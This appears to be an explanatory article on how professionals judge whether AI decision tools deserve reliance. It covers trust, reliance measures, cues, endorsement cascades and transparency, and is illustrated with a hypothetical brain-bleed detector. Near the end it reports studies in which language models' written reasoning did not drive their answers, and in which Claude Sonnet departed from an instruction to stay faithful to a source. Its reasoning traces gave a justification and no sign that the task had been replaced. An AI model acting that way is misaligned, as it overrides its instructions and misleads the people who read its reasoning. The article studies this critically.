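# How users judge whether an AI decision tool can be relied on

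## AI decision tools, trust and reliance

An AI decision tool is software that gives a prediction, a classification or a recommendation to a person, who then makes the decision. Radiologists use such tools to pick out urgent scans. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center have worked with AI weather models since June 2025. They still choose which models to weigh for each storm, because a single model can "wildly flip" its projected track from one run to the next, according to the centre's operations chief (The Straits Times, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026). Since August 2016, child welfare staff in Allegheny County have used a risk model to help them decide how to respond to reports of suspected abuse or neglect (Allegheny County, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*). Other high-stakes uses include credit scoring and decisions on bail and parole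 (Visser, Peters and colleagues, *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, 2023).

In each of these jobs, someone receives an output and has to decide how much weight to give it. To do that, they must judge whether the tool deserves any weight in this kind of case, in this place, today. Accuracy figures help, but they leave much of that judgement to the user.

### What accuracy leaves open

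In a hypothetical emergency department, a radiologist reads head scans with a tool that flags suspected brain bleeds. The radiologist sees the scan and the flag, if there is one, and signs the report. The tool's sensitivity is 90%, meaning that it flags 90 out of 100 scans with a bleed and misses 10. Its specificity is also 90%, meaning that it leaves 90 out of 100 scans without a bleed unflagged and raises a false alarm on 10.

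The radiologist and the figures are fictional, though real products come close to these figures. In routine use, one of the three tools in *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* flagged 264 of 283 bleeds (93%) and correctly cleared 728 of 788 clean scans (92%). Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, ran three products on the same 3,902 scans from a Stockholm hospital. The best flagged 159 of 176 bleeds (90%) and correctly cleared 3,687 of 3,726 clean scans (99%). The other two found only 61% and 64% of the bleeds.

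Such figures are averages over many scans, but a radiologist has to judge one scan at a time. Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial tool on 2,153 emergency scans in Geneva in *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*. The tool's sensitivity was 84% overall and 98% for patients with several types of bleeding at once, but it caught two of eight chronic subdural haematomas (older bleeds under the outer lining of the brain). Sensitivity also varies between hospitals, ranging from 68% to 92% across six studies of the same software that Pedrini and colleagues compared. Neither sensitivity nor specificity is the chance that a given flag is right, which also depends on how common bleeds are among the scans.

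Users can be uneasy about an accurate tool when they don't know why it gets the right answer. Hurricane experts interviewed for KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) rate Google DeepMind's model as the best they have seen. One of them, Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami, is still uneasy about not knowing why the model is right, saying "we like to know why you're getting the right answer."

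### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is the willingness to risk harm from another's errors because one expects the other to do its task. This shortens a definition that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman gave in 1995 for trust inside organisations. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) applies their definition to AI. According to *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025), research on people and AI more often uses Lee and See's definition, in which trust is an attitude: the user expects the system to help achieve some goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Willingness is not quite the same as an attitude, but both are states of mind, and both definitions require something to be at stake. For example, a radiologist who ignores an AI tool when reading every scan risks nothing from its errors and so has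 no occasion to trust it.

Researchers use "trustworthiness" in two senses without always separating them. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, found the term used both for a property of the system and for a user's perception of it. Separate terms make the difference clear. Actual trustworthiness is how far the tool deserves to be relied on for a given task and setting. Perceived trustworthiness is the user's estimate of that, based on cues, meaning any information that seems to bear on the question. Two radiologists can reach different estimates of the same tool if one judges it from months of use and the other from a certificate.

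The words "task and setting" matter in the first definition because the same software can deserve more reliance in one place than in another. Mehrotra and colleagues argue for a socio-technical view, which considers the tool together with the people, routines and institutions around it. At the Stockholm hospital, a second radiologist rereads every scan within a few days and can catch an earlier miss. The software deserves less reliance at a hospital where scans are read only once. *(Re)Conceptualizing trustworthy AI* (2025) argues that even when a developer has met every standard for trustworthy AI, users still assess whether and when to believe an output, and their judgments vary with time pressure and stakes.

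Finally, reliance is acting on the tool's output, a behaviour that others can observe. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes the same distinction between accepting vulnerability and acting on advice, and cites earlier studies in which people took an AI's advice despite reservations about the system.

### Where trust and reliance come apart

Users may not recognize that a tool deserves reliance, or may recognize it and still not trust the tool. They can also ignore a tool they trust or follow one they do not.

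A user may trust a tool but not follow it. Schlicker and colleagues attribute this to the perceived stakes. People with a high opinion of a system may still do the task themselves if a mistake would be serious enough. Suppose the radiologist's next patient has a suspected stroke and is about to receive a clot-dissolving drug, which could kill someone with a brain bleed. The tool flags nothing. The radiologist may think well of the tool and still go through the scan slice by slice.

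People may also follow a tool they don't trust because they are short of time or want to conform, as Schlicker and colleagues note. They may also do so because they are under orders. *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes an alert at UC Davis Medical Center that flagged one of the oncology nurse Melissa Beebe's patients for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Beebe was sure that the algorithm had failed to allow for the patient's leukaemia. But she understood the hospital's rules to require the sepsis protocol unless a physician approved an exception, so she drew the blood even though she didn't believe the alert. The test came back negative. The hospital maintains that the protocol is a recommendation and that nurses should use their clinical judgement.

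Nobody has measured well how common this is. In a survey of 1,042 nurses by the union National Nurses United, which Becker's Hospital Review also reports, 24% said that AI had prompted them towards choices they thought were against patients' interests. Of those, 31% could not override the algorithm and 34% needed someone's permission. The union is in dispute with hospitals over AI, so the percentages deserve some caution. Orders can also produce a weaker form of reliance, in which staff act on an alert without having to accept what it implies. An intensive care nurse in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* estimates that half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false, yet hospital policy has staff evaluate each one.

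People also follow tools they think poorly of, even when nobody orders them to. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss five reasoning questions with a chatbot and told them the correct answer after each one. For one group, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer on the first four questions. On the fifth, these students still switched to its answer 61% of the time, compared with about 40% expected by chance. Afterwards, they rated how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation at 2.5 on a seven-point scale.

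Several features of the experiment limit what that result shows. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to persuade, and the fifth question was one the student had been least sure about. In a later experiment with questions that people had answered correctly and confidently, the consistently wrong chatbot persuaded them 21% of the time, which was not reliably above chance. The students also rated the chatbot after the fifth round of feedback, so some of their low opinion may have formed too late to affect their last answer. And unlike this chatbot, a tool that flags scans does not present arguments for its answers. Still, most of the students accepted the chatbot's fifth answer after seeing that its first four were wrong.

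Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) had little trust in AI answers, which they said contained invented facts and weak mathematics, but they relied on them heavily. They trusted human experts more but relied on them less, partly because of social barriers to asking a person.

Trust still affects what people do with an AI tool, but a user's level of trust alone is a rather poor predictor of what they will do. In an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between participants' trust in the system and their tendency to follow it. Trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people agreed with the AI. Participants who trusted the system less tended to use the underlying evidence more; one explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

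### Over-reliance, under-reliance and appropriate reliance

Over-reliance is following a tool's outputs when they are wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting them when they are right. Appropriate reliance avoids both errors. Older work on automation often uses the terms "overtrust" and "disuse" instead, as do Visser and colleagues, although "overtrust" describes an attitude and over-reliance is an act.

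The absence of a flag is also an output. A radiologist over-relies on the tool by calling a calcium deposit a bleed because the tool flagged it, or by signing off a scan as clear because no flag appeared, when it contains one of the 10 in 100 bleeds that the tool misses. Dismissing a correct flag as an artefact would be under-reliance.

Appropriate reliance is a demanding standard because it requires users to be able to tell the tool's good outputs from its bad ones. A radiologist who copied the tool every time would be right on 90% of scans but would over-rely on it for the other 10%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) makes this point about accurate systems generally, arguing that users who accept every output can get good results but are merely complying. How often people can tell good outputs from bad is a separate empirical question.

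### How researchers measure trust and reliance

Trust is a state of mind, so researchers mostly measure it with questionnaires. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of publications that measure trust in AI use them. The most popular questionnaire dates from 2000 and has 12 items, seven about trust and five about distrust, which many studies average into a single score. Scharowski and colleagues tested it on 1,485 people, who watched trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems at work and rated them. A single score fitted the answers poorly, while separate scores for trust and distrust fitted acceptably. A user could therefore expect a tool to help and still watch it closely, which an average would hide.

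*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a three-item scale from 2025 that predicts people's intention to rely on a system, but warns that a trust score alone cannot establish good judgement. Personality measures predict less well. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which a person's general readiness to trust did not predict reliance.

Researchers measure reliance by observing what people do. Usually the participant gives a first answer, sees the tool's output and then gives a final answer; 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed worked this way. One measure of reliance, the agreement fraction, is the share of all final decisions that match the tool's output. Another, the switch fraction, is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the tool's answer.

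The agreement fraction and the switch fraction can give very different impressions of how much a radiologist relies on a tool. For example, if a radiologist reads 100 scans, initially disagrees with the tool on 20, and switches to its answer on 5 of those, the agreement fraction is 85% but the switch fraction is 25%. In 80 of the 85 agreements, the radiologist had reached the same answer before seeing the tool's. If a hospital shows the tool's flag together with the scan, there is no record of the radiologist's initial answer, so only the agreement fraction can be calculated.

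For numerical answers, researchers use the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If a forecaster first estimates a storm's peak wind at 90 knots, the model gives 110, and the forecaster settles on 95, the weight is (95 − 90) ÷ (110 − 90) = 0.25. This means the forecaster moved a quarter of the way toward the model's estimate. A weight of 0 means the forecaster kept the first estimate, and a weight of 1 means the forecaster adopted the model's. The weight is undefined when the model's estimate equals the forecaster's first one.

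All three measures record whether users changed their answers or agreed with the tool, but not whether they were right to do so. To judge that, researchers must also know the correct answer, and even then they disagree about what to count. If the radiologist has already missed a bleed and the tool misses it too, an older scoring method counts this as over-reliance, while a newer one excludes the case because the tool changed nothing. In 20 of the 22 studies the participants were novices, so the findings are less certain for professionals.

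### Five grounds for the judgement

Professionals draw on five main factors when they judge whether a tool can be relied on. Transparency is what the user can see of how the tool was built, how it works and why it gave an output. Track record is evidence of the tool's past performance, which the radiologist may have seen first-hand or read in a report. Contextual fit is how well the tool suits the cases, task, workflow and institution in which people use it. Domain expertise is skill in the work itself, here reading scans, as distinct from familiarity with the tool or knowledge of AI. Accountability is being answerable for a decision and its results, and liability is its legal form.

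Transparency, track record and contextual fit are properties of the tool, though fit is always relative to the place where the tool is used. Expertise is a property of the person judging the tool. Accountability is part of the arrangement under which that person uses it, and it can change what the radiologist does with a flag even when the software and the scan stay the same.

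## How a user gets from evidence to a judgement

The radiologist in the emergency department cannot directly observe how trustworthy the tool actually is. The radiologist has to work out how much reliance it deserves from cues such as a flag on a scan, a sensitivity figure in the manual, a certificate on the vendor's website and perhaps a colleague's praise for the software. People judge a new acquaintance's character in roughly the same way, from how they talk and dress. Schlicker and colleagues knew of no earlier research that explicitly set out how users judge a tool from such cues, so they built their Trustworthiness Assessment Model from psychological theories about how people judge one another.

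### What the user is trying to infer

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, whose definition of trust the field borrowed, divided trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence in a specific domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit. Integrity is keeping to principles that person finds acceptable. Benevolence and integrity fit software badly because a program has no wishes or principles. In 2004 Lee and See used performance, process and purpose instead. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) describes these as what the automation does, how it operates and why someone developed it. With purpose, the user judges the benevolence of the developers rather than that of the machine.

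For the head-scan tool, performance is whether it finds bleeds. Process is whether it finds them by responding to blood rather than to something else, such as a mark that the scanner for the sickest patients leaves on its images. Purpose is the vendor's aim, such as whether it set the alarm threshold to suit emergency readers or to look good in a sales comparison. A tool can do well on one of these and badly on another. If it has been responding to the scanner's mark, its accuracy figures will look good until the hospital replaces that scanner. The distinction also helps explain Brian McNoldy's unease about Google DeepMind's hurricane model. He had no complaint about its performance but could not see its process.

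Schlicker and colleagues add the user's own standards, which they picture as a list of requirements with a box beside each. Actual trustworthiness is how the list would look if someone could fill it in perfectly, and perceived trustworthiness is how the user fills it in, with ticks, crosses and usually some blanks. So the same software can be trustworthy for one person and not for another. If users require the tool to do better than they would alone, a novice might accept 85% accuracy while an expert needs 95%. Results can also differ between two patients with the same requirement. If a program recognises melanoma with 95% accuracy on light skin and 80% on dark skin, it meets a 90% standard for a patient with light skin but not for one with dark skin.

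Schlicker and colleagues accept the awkward consequence that users can raise a tool's actual trustworthiness by lowering their standards. This makes sense for the users they have in mind, who expect machines to be nearly perfect. It makes less sense for a radiologist who stops caring about small bleeds, because patients with small bleeds still need them found. For professional tools, the requirements should probably come from the job rather than from the user's preferences.

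### Four ways to misjudge a tool

The core of the model dates from the 1950s, when the psychologist Egon Brunswik described judgement as looking through a lens. A quality that nobody can observe, such as how extraverted a person is, lies on the far side, and the observer's estimate of it lies on the near side. The cues lie in between. Each cue may be related to the hidden quality strongly, weakly or not at all, and the observer gives each one some weight in the estimate. Suppose that talkativeness is closely related to extraversion and a colourful wardrobe hardly at all. An observer who gives most weight to the wardrobe will often be wrong, however carefully they look.

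In 1995 David Funder, who studied how people judge personality, named four conditions for judging accurately, and Schlicker and colleagues applied them to AI. A cue must be relevant and available, and the observer must detect it and use it correctly. Any of these conditions can fail in the emergency department.

The radiologist may be impressed if the tool draws a crisp red outline round every suspected bleed. A worse tool could draw outlines just as crisp, so their look is not relevant to whether the tool is reliable, although it may still strongly influence the radiologist's judgement. Schlicker and colleagues give the example of human-like design, which can raise trust but which a developer can add to any system. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025), which uses the model to compare a university's own chatbot with ChatGPT, makes a similar point about interface design in general.

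Other cues are highly relevant, but users cannot get them. The tool that Pedrini and colleagues tested missed most chronic subdural haematomas, and a radiologist reading the scan of an elderly patient who fell three weeks ago would want to know that. If the vendor publishes only an overall sensitivity, the radiologist cannot find out the tool's sensitivity for chronic haematomas.

Suppose the vendor does publish results for each type of bleed, but the hospital puts them behind a small grey link in the settings menu. A radiologist with six scans waiting at three in the morning doesn't open the link, and so fails to detect a cue that is available. Schlicker and colleagues list time pressure, mood, limited attention and low-contrast screens among the possible causes.

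Utilization fails when the radiologist has the right figure but draws the wrong conclusion from it. For example, the radiologist could easily take 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity to mean that nine in ten flags are right. If 100 of every 1,000 scans contain a bleed, the tool flags 90 of them, but it also flags 90 of the 900 clean scans, so only half of its flags are right. Users can also give evidence the wrong weight. Schlicker and colleagues cite research suggesting that lay people give a few experiences of their own more weight than results from large-scale testing, and that a tool's errors count for more when they come early.

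The remedy depends on which condition has failed. Radiologists who have been taught to interpret sensitivity still cannot use a figure that the vendor never released, and releasing it will not help if nobody opens the link to it.

A user who misjudges a tool is not always to blame. Schlicker and colleagues distinguish an accurate assessment, which matches the tool's actual trustworthiness, from a justified one, which makes proper use of the cues the user had. Suppose the hospital replaces its scanner over a weekend and the tool starts to miss small bleeds. On Monday a radiologist relies on it as before, because it has produced good results for two years. That judgement is justified but inaccurate, and more training for the radiologist would not have improved it. A warning that the old results no longer applied might have, and Schlicker and colleagues suggest giving performance figures an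 expiry date.

The model is theoretical, and the paper that introduces it reports no experiment. Schlicker and colleagues expect that a single cue, or the order in which cues arrive, can shift the whole judgement, but they leave the details of how users combine cues to later research. For now, the model is more useful for identifying where a judgement can go wrong than for predicting what a particular radiologist will conclude.

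### Cues that a bad tool could copy

The vendor has been honest so far, but Liao and Sundar also worry about dishonest vendors and honest ones who design badly. They call a cue warranted if it meets three conditions: the tool's maker uses it truthfully, it reflects something about the tool's ability, process or purpose, and it leads the intended users to trust the tool about as much as they should. Researchers could test the last condition by giving radiologists two versions of the head-scan tool, one that finds 90% of bleeds and one that finds 60%, both with a coloured heat map over the suspicious region. If the radiologists trust the two about equally, the heat map doesn't help them tell a good tool from a bad one.

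Users may judge a tool badly because they take short cuts. Liao and Sundar draw on communication research, in which people either examine information systematically or, when they lack the motivation or ability, fall back on rules of thumb. One such rule is that anything an authority has certified must be sound. Another is that a system that offers explanations must be capable, and people can apply that rule without reading the explanations. Some rules of thumb are reasonable. A radiologist with twenty years' experience can reasonably think better of a tool because it agrees with their own readings, since those readings are mostly right. When a student does the same, the agreement may only mean that the tool shares their mistakes.

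Liao and Sundar address deliberate deception with an idea from evolutionary theory, that a signal is reliable when those who lack the quality it indicates don't have the resources to produce it. They want the AI industry to favour cues that require substantial resources to present. An accuracy figure requires fewer resources than a user-friendly display of explanations. Comprehensive documentation, a good record of audits and certification by an established board are among the cues that require more. They concede that relying on such cues could put smaller companies at a disadvantage.

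Expense alone is not enough for the evolutionary argument to hold, because the maker of a poor tool can buy a polished display for the same price as the maker of a good one. An independent audit is better evidence, because a poor tool would probably fail it. So the radiologist should ask of any cue whether a bad tool could have it too. Even an honest cue can mislead users. Liao and Sundar cite several studies in which technically sound explanations led people to trust or rely on AI too much.

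### Borrowed judgement

Much of what the radiologist knows about the tool comes from other people. Schlicker and colleagues call evidence that comes straight from the system, such as a flag that turned out to be right, a primary cue. They call evidence from someone else's assessment, such as a certificate or a colleague's recommendation, a secondary cue. On the second level of their model, each party assesses the tool, partly from cues that others have left, and then leaves cues of its own.

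Suppose the developer of the head-scan tool tests it on several thousand scans, learns how it does on each type of bleed, and publishes an overall sensitivity and specificity. A certification body checks those figures and the documentation against regulations and grants a label. The hospital's managers see the label, a price and a promise of shorter waits, and enthusiastically announce the purchase. A colleague tries the tool for a few weeks and calls it pretty good. The radiologist hears "certified" and "pretty good", but not about the weak results on chronic subdurals, which the developer knew about from the beginning. Nobody lied, but each party passed on only a summary of what mattered to it.

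People along the chain have different priorities. In Schlicker and colleagues' examples, developers want to beat the best existing system on a benchmark, certifiers apply criteria from public and scientific debate, and managers want lower costs and risks. A user who sees a "trustworthy AI" label may assume that it covers their own requirements and not check any further. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) found a similar difference when they reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance metrics, while the clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and act on it within their existing routine.

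Some secondary cues are deliberately false. Schlicker and colleagues cite the fraudulent data in the Volkswagen emissions scandal as an example. Users can also send cues back to developers. A radiologist's bug report, for instance, may lower the developer's own opinion of the tool and lead to a better version.

Relying on other people's judgement is still sensible and mostly unavoidable, because few radiologists could audit the training data of every product in the department, or would have the time. But the radiologist then has to judge the source as well as the tool, and people partly go by where a tool comes from. Dunker, Bergsjø and colleagues (2026), in *Is accuracy enough?*, surveyed 64 staff and 129 patients in Norwegian clinical neurophysiology, which tests how nerves, muscles and the brain work. Among the staff, 52% said they would trust an AI system more if it came from Norway,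 50% if it came from Europe, and only 9% if it came from elsewhere in the world. 61% said they would trust a system more if it was trained on Norwegian data.

Training data is a relevant cue, because a tool is more likely to work on patients similar to those it learned from. The developer's nationality is less informative about the software, although it may be a proxy for laws and institutions that the respondents know. Only 8% of the staff trusted commercial suppliers to handle health data properly when training AI, while 78% trusted public healthcare providers to do so. The respondents were a small group who chose to answer, in a country with unusually strong trust in public institutions, so these figures may not apply elsewhere.

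### Ten endorsements, one test

Multiple endorsements can also mislead, because they may all rest on one person's test. Suppose ten radiologists at the hospital recommend the tool, but only the first has tested it. That radiologist tried it on their own scans for a month and came away with a good impression. The second was busy and relied on the first one's recommendation. The third heard two recommendations, the fourth heard three, and so on up to the tenth.

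To see what the ten recommendations are worth, assume that the tool was equally likely to be suitable or unsuitable for this hospital before anyone tried it. Assume also that a month's trial leaves a good impression 70% of the time if the tool is suitable and 30% of the time if it is not. One good trial then moves the odds from 1:1 to 7:3, which is a 70% chance that the tool is suitable. Ten separate good trials would multiply the odds by 7/3 ten times:

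(7/3)¹⁰ ≈ 4,784

The odds would be nearly 4,800 to 1. Ten recommendations that all go back to the same trial leave them at 7:3.

An eleventh radiologist tries the tool for a month and gets a bad impression. Weighed against one good trial, this should bring the odds back to 1 to 1. But the eleventh has heard ten recommendations, and if they count these as ten good trials, the odds after their own bad month are still about 2,050 to 1 in the tool's favour. So they attribute the month to bad luck, don't mention it and recommend the tool like everyone else. In an information cascade like this, people have what looks like a good reason to ignore their own evidence, and those who come later never hear of it.

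The eleventh radiologist can partly solve this problem in a few minutes by asking each colleague what they have seen the tool do, rather than what they think of it. The answers would show that only one of the ten recommendations is based on first-hand experience.

### How much other people count

Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, concluded from 14 interviews that other people influence trust in an AI system more than the system's features do. Their interviewees talked about trusting the team that built a system, its other users, and the people who would use it to make decisions about them. Eight of the 14 thought knowing a system had a certificate affected trust. Five of those eight, all people subject to AI-assisted decisions, stressed that it mattered who had issued the certificate. One interviewee thought people trust Tesla's products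 because they love Elon Musk's personality, even when the products don't benefit them.

That conclusion is too strong to apply to professionals who use AI tools, because the study did not interview them as users. Seven of the interviewees developed or managed AI systems, and the other seven had been through AI-assisted decisions about jobs, loans or access to services. The study's findings about users are largely developers' opinions of them. People who never use a system themselves have little besides other people to help them judge it.

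Interviews with professionals support a weaker version of this claim. In *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, 11 health professionals discussed a tool for ruling out heart disease. Five thought it important that colleagues trust and use the tool, while ten named validity (robust performance and testing on outside data). Interviews like these cannot show how heavily users weigh a colleague's opinion against a few points of accuracy. Measuring that takes a choice experiment, in which people pick between tools that differ in both.

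Eight of the 20 heart patients in the same study would trust the tool as long as their doctor did. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a rapid review, likewise found three studies in which patients were more likely to trust an AI system that their clinical team endorsed. But three of the 20 heart patients said the reverse, that the tool could support their trust in the doctor's diagnosis, and a patient who reasoned both ways would be reasoning in a circle.

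People in interviews may leave out what they take for granted, which is a reason to watch them at work. For *Holding AI to Account* (2022), Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield observed breast cancer screening and meetings where teams plan cancer treatment. They argue that research on trustworthy AI usually considers a single user with a single system, and so overlooks how much people's reasoning about AI, and their trust in it, depends on accountability within the organisation. In the emergency department, the radiologist might trust a flag partly because they know that a colleague will reread the scan and that someone will ask about a miss.

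Users' confidence in institutions can be misplaced. The Dutch clinicians in Mingels and Penders' analysis largely left trust and accountability to institutions, yet they reported limited legal and organisational support for dealing with uncertain or wrong outputs.

Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, deny that trustworthiness is a property a system can have. They draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people are persons through their relationships with others. On their account, people trust an arrangement of institutions, professionals and ways of holding them to account, and the software is only one part of it. They add that people with experience of surveillance or discrimination may be rational to distrust an AI system that complies with every standard.

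Schlicker and colleagues could fit some of this into their model, as secondary cues and as differences in users' standards, but obligation is harder to fit. The radiologist can predict from a vendor's history that it will probably correct a fault, but trusting the vendor also involves thinking that it owes users the correction. On either view, the radiologist needs an estimate of how well the software works, because if the tool misses four bleeds in ten, a good relationship with the vendor will not help the radiologist find them tonight.

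### Where the five factors come from

What professionals say when researchers ask them about trust can be sorted into five factors: transparency, track record, contextual fit, domain expertise and accountability. In *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers*, Tun, Abdul Rahman and colleagues (2025) reviewed 27 studies and identified eight themes, most of which overlap with one or more of these factors.

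| Theme in Tun and colleagues | Examples of what raised or lowered trust | Closest of the five factors |
|---|---|---|
| System transparency | Lowered by black-box algorithms and unclear recommendations | Transparency |
| Training and familiarity | Raised by training and experience with the system | None exactly |
| System usability | Raised by watching the system at work; lowered by disruption to workflow | Track record, contextual fit |
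| Clinical reliability | Lowered by doubts about accuracy | Track record |
| Credibility and validation | Raised by sound development methods; lowered by too little outside testing | Track record, contextual fit |
| Ethical considerations | Lowered by worries about medical liability | Accountability |
| Human-centric design | Raised by recommendations that users can interpret; lowered by fear of dehumanised care | Transparency, in part |
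| Customization and control | Raised by being able to adjust the system and ask questions | Contextual fit, in part |

The eight themes are rather untidy. Tun and colleagues put randomised trials under transparency, although a trial is evidence of how well a tool performs. They put colleagues' endorsements under usability and the credibility of developers under ethics. Domain expertise has no theme of its own, perhaps because it belongs to the user and most of the themes describe the system. Individual studies do cover it. For example, York and colleagues surveyed British clinicians and medical students about AI for reading trauma X-rays, and listed respondents' level of training and confidence in interpreting X-rays among the factors in trust.

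Most of the 27 studies relied on interviews, so the themes show what people say matters to them, not how much each factor changes what they do. The review is also not independent of Vereschak and colleagues' interviews, because it includes them among the 27, even though hardly any of the interviewees worked in health care.

Endorsement is the most obvious omission from the five factors. Henry and colleagues, in another of the 27 studies, interviewed 20 physicians and nurses about a sepsis alert and found that recommendations from colleagues and experts were among the things that affected trust. Endorsement is left out because it passes on someone else's reasons for trusting the tool. A colleague's recommendation of the head-scan tool is only as good as what the colleague knows about the tool's results, its workings or its fit with the department.

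The five factors also omit workload, fear of losing one's job and worry that care will become less personal. Any of these could put a clinician off using a tool, even one that can be relied on.

Professionals may consider several of the factors together. Participants in *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* thought an AI tool was potentially useful only if its outputs were locally validated, transparent, clinically explained and endorsed by the institution. One senior cardiologist would not fully trust a tool until it had proved that "it works safely in our patients and in our hospital", a standard that combines track record with contextual fit.

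## Transparency and what it does to trust

A radiologist who wants a more transparent head-scan tool might want, for example, a description of the scans it was trained on or the reason it flagged a particular patient. Both count as transparency, but a vendor can supply one without the other.

| What the user sees | Example | Question it can help to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation of data and design | A sheet listing the hospitals, scanners and patients behind the training scans | Did the tool learn from cases like mine? |
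| Explanation of a single output | A heat map over the part of the scan that most affected the score | What made the tool flag this scan? |
| Stated confidence | "Bleed: 93%" | How likely is this flag to be right? |
| Cited sources | A link to a passage in a clinical guideline | Where can I check this? |
| Written reasoning | The steps that a language model (the software behind chatbots) writes out on the way to an answer | Is there a good argument for this answer? |

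The information an AI tool discloses may not tell users what they need to know. For example, when a tool flags a scan for a radiologist with 93% confidence, that score is informative only if about 93 of every 100 flags with that score are right, and the radiologist can't tell that from the score.

In technical papers, an "interpretable" model is one whose workings people can read directly, while an "explainable" one needs a second model to describe it. The term "explicable" also covers who is responsible. But *Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare*, a review, found that papers on emergency care did not clearly distinguish these terms.

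### Where the knowledge comes from

Kostick-Quenet, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Trust criteria for artificial intelligence in health*, distinguish source explainability, which concerns where a tool's knowledge comes from, from functional explainability, which concerns how the tool turns an input into an output. They drew the distinction from interviews with 14 physicians, 6 nurse coordinators and 18 patients about a calculator, then in development, for predicting how long someone with advanced heart failure would survive with an implanted heart pump.

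Neither the physicians nor the patients seriously objected to an opaque calculation, but they did ask about the data. Two physicians raised problems that even a perfect explanation of the calculation would not reveal. One would accept only figures for one particular model of pump. The other pointed out that the existing registries cover patients whom a hospital had already chosen for a pump, so they can't show what happens to a patient who goes without one.

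Physicians cared more about how the calculator worked when it might contradict them. One said it would be hard to go against their own clinical judgement without seeing which variables the estimate was based on. Nobody had used the tool yet, but the physicians' answers suggest that a vendor has the wrong priorities if it offers a polished heat map without describing its training data. Kostick-Quenet and colleagues favour labels that state a tool's intended use, the make-up of its training data and the settings in which its developers validated it.

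### The argument for explanations

Clinicians say they want to understand what a tool tells them. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments. Of these, 79% agreed that understanding AI outputs raises trust, and 79% (not necessarily the same people) agreed that over-reliance on AI puts patients at risk. Only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights. The respondents were volunteers, and only 22 had used AI in their clinical work.

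These answers fit together if understanding shows clinicians which outputs deserve trust. If explanations raise trust whatever the output, they will produce the over-reliance that most of the respondents feared. The hopeful view rests on four premises:

1. Explanations reflect how the tool works.
2. Users understand them.
3. Understanding lets users spot errors.
4. Spotting errors makes users' trust warranted.

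Much of the research tests only whether explainability correlates with trust, without examining the steps between them. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a weak correlation of about 0.2, so explainability accounted for about 4% of the variation in trust. Results differed considerably between studies, and the literature search mostly predates research on language models. More importantly, a correlation with trust can't show whether the tools deserved that trust.

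### Do explanations reflect how the tool works?

Users can understand a short scoring rule by reading the points and adding them up. Nobody can do this with the millions of parameters in a deep neural network, so engineers use a second method to explain its output. Some methods fit a simpler model that approximates the complex one, and others produce a heat map. Either can misrepresent the original model. For example, if a head-scan tool responds to a scanner's mark, an inaccurate heat map might highlight the brain instead of the mark and falsely reassure users.

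A language model's explanation may not be an attempt to describe how it produced its answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that a model typically gives reasons why its answer is correct, which may differ from the reasons it produced that answer.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes a way to test whether a model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes out. Researchers delete one written step and check whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the step wasn't necessary. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, steps were necessary less than 18% of the time. In OpenAI's o4-mini, a model built for reasoning, they were necessary 74–88% of the time on five of six tasks. On the sixth task, medical questions, which matters most to doctors, the figure was only 24%.

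A low score means that a doctor who reads the written steps can't assume they produced the answer. The steps may still be true, since a model may be able to fill in a missing one.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines what models write when they depart from an instruction to stay faithful to a source document. In one set of these tasks, Claude Sonnet argued in 65% of its reasoning traces that the source was misinformation, then produced an unfaithful output. GPT-4o's most common failure was to discuss the document's structure without mentioning the departure. DeepSeek-V3 was the most faithful of the three, at 81%. Claude's traces gave a reason for the departure, but someone who hadn't seen the original instruction would find reasoning that looked responsible and no sign that the model had replaced its assigned task.

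The percentages may differ for models released since then. For now, the first premise holds for simple models, is uncertain for heat maps, and often fails for written reasoning.

### Do users understand them?

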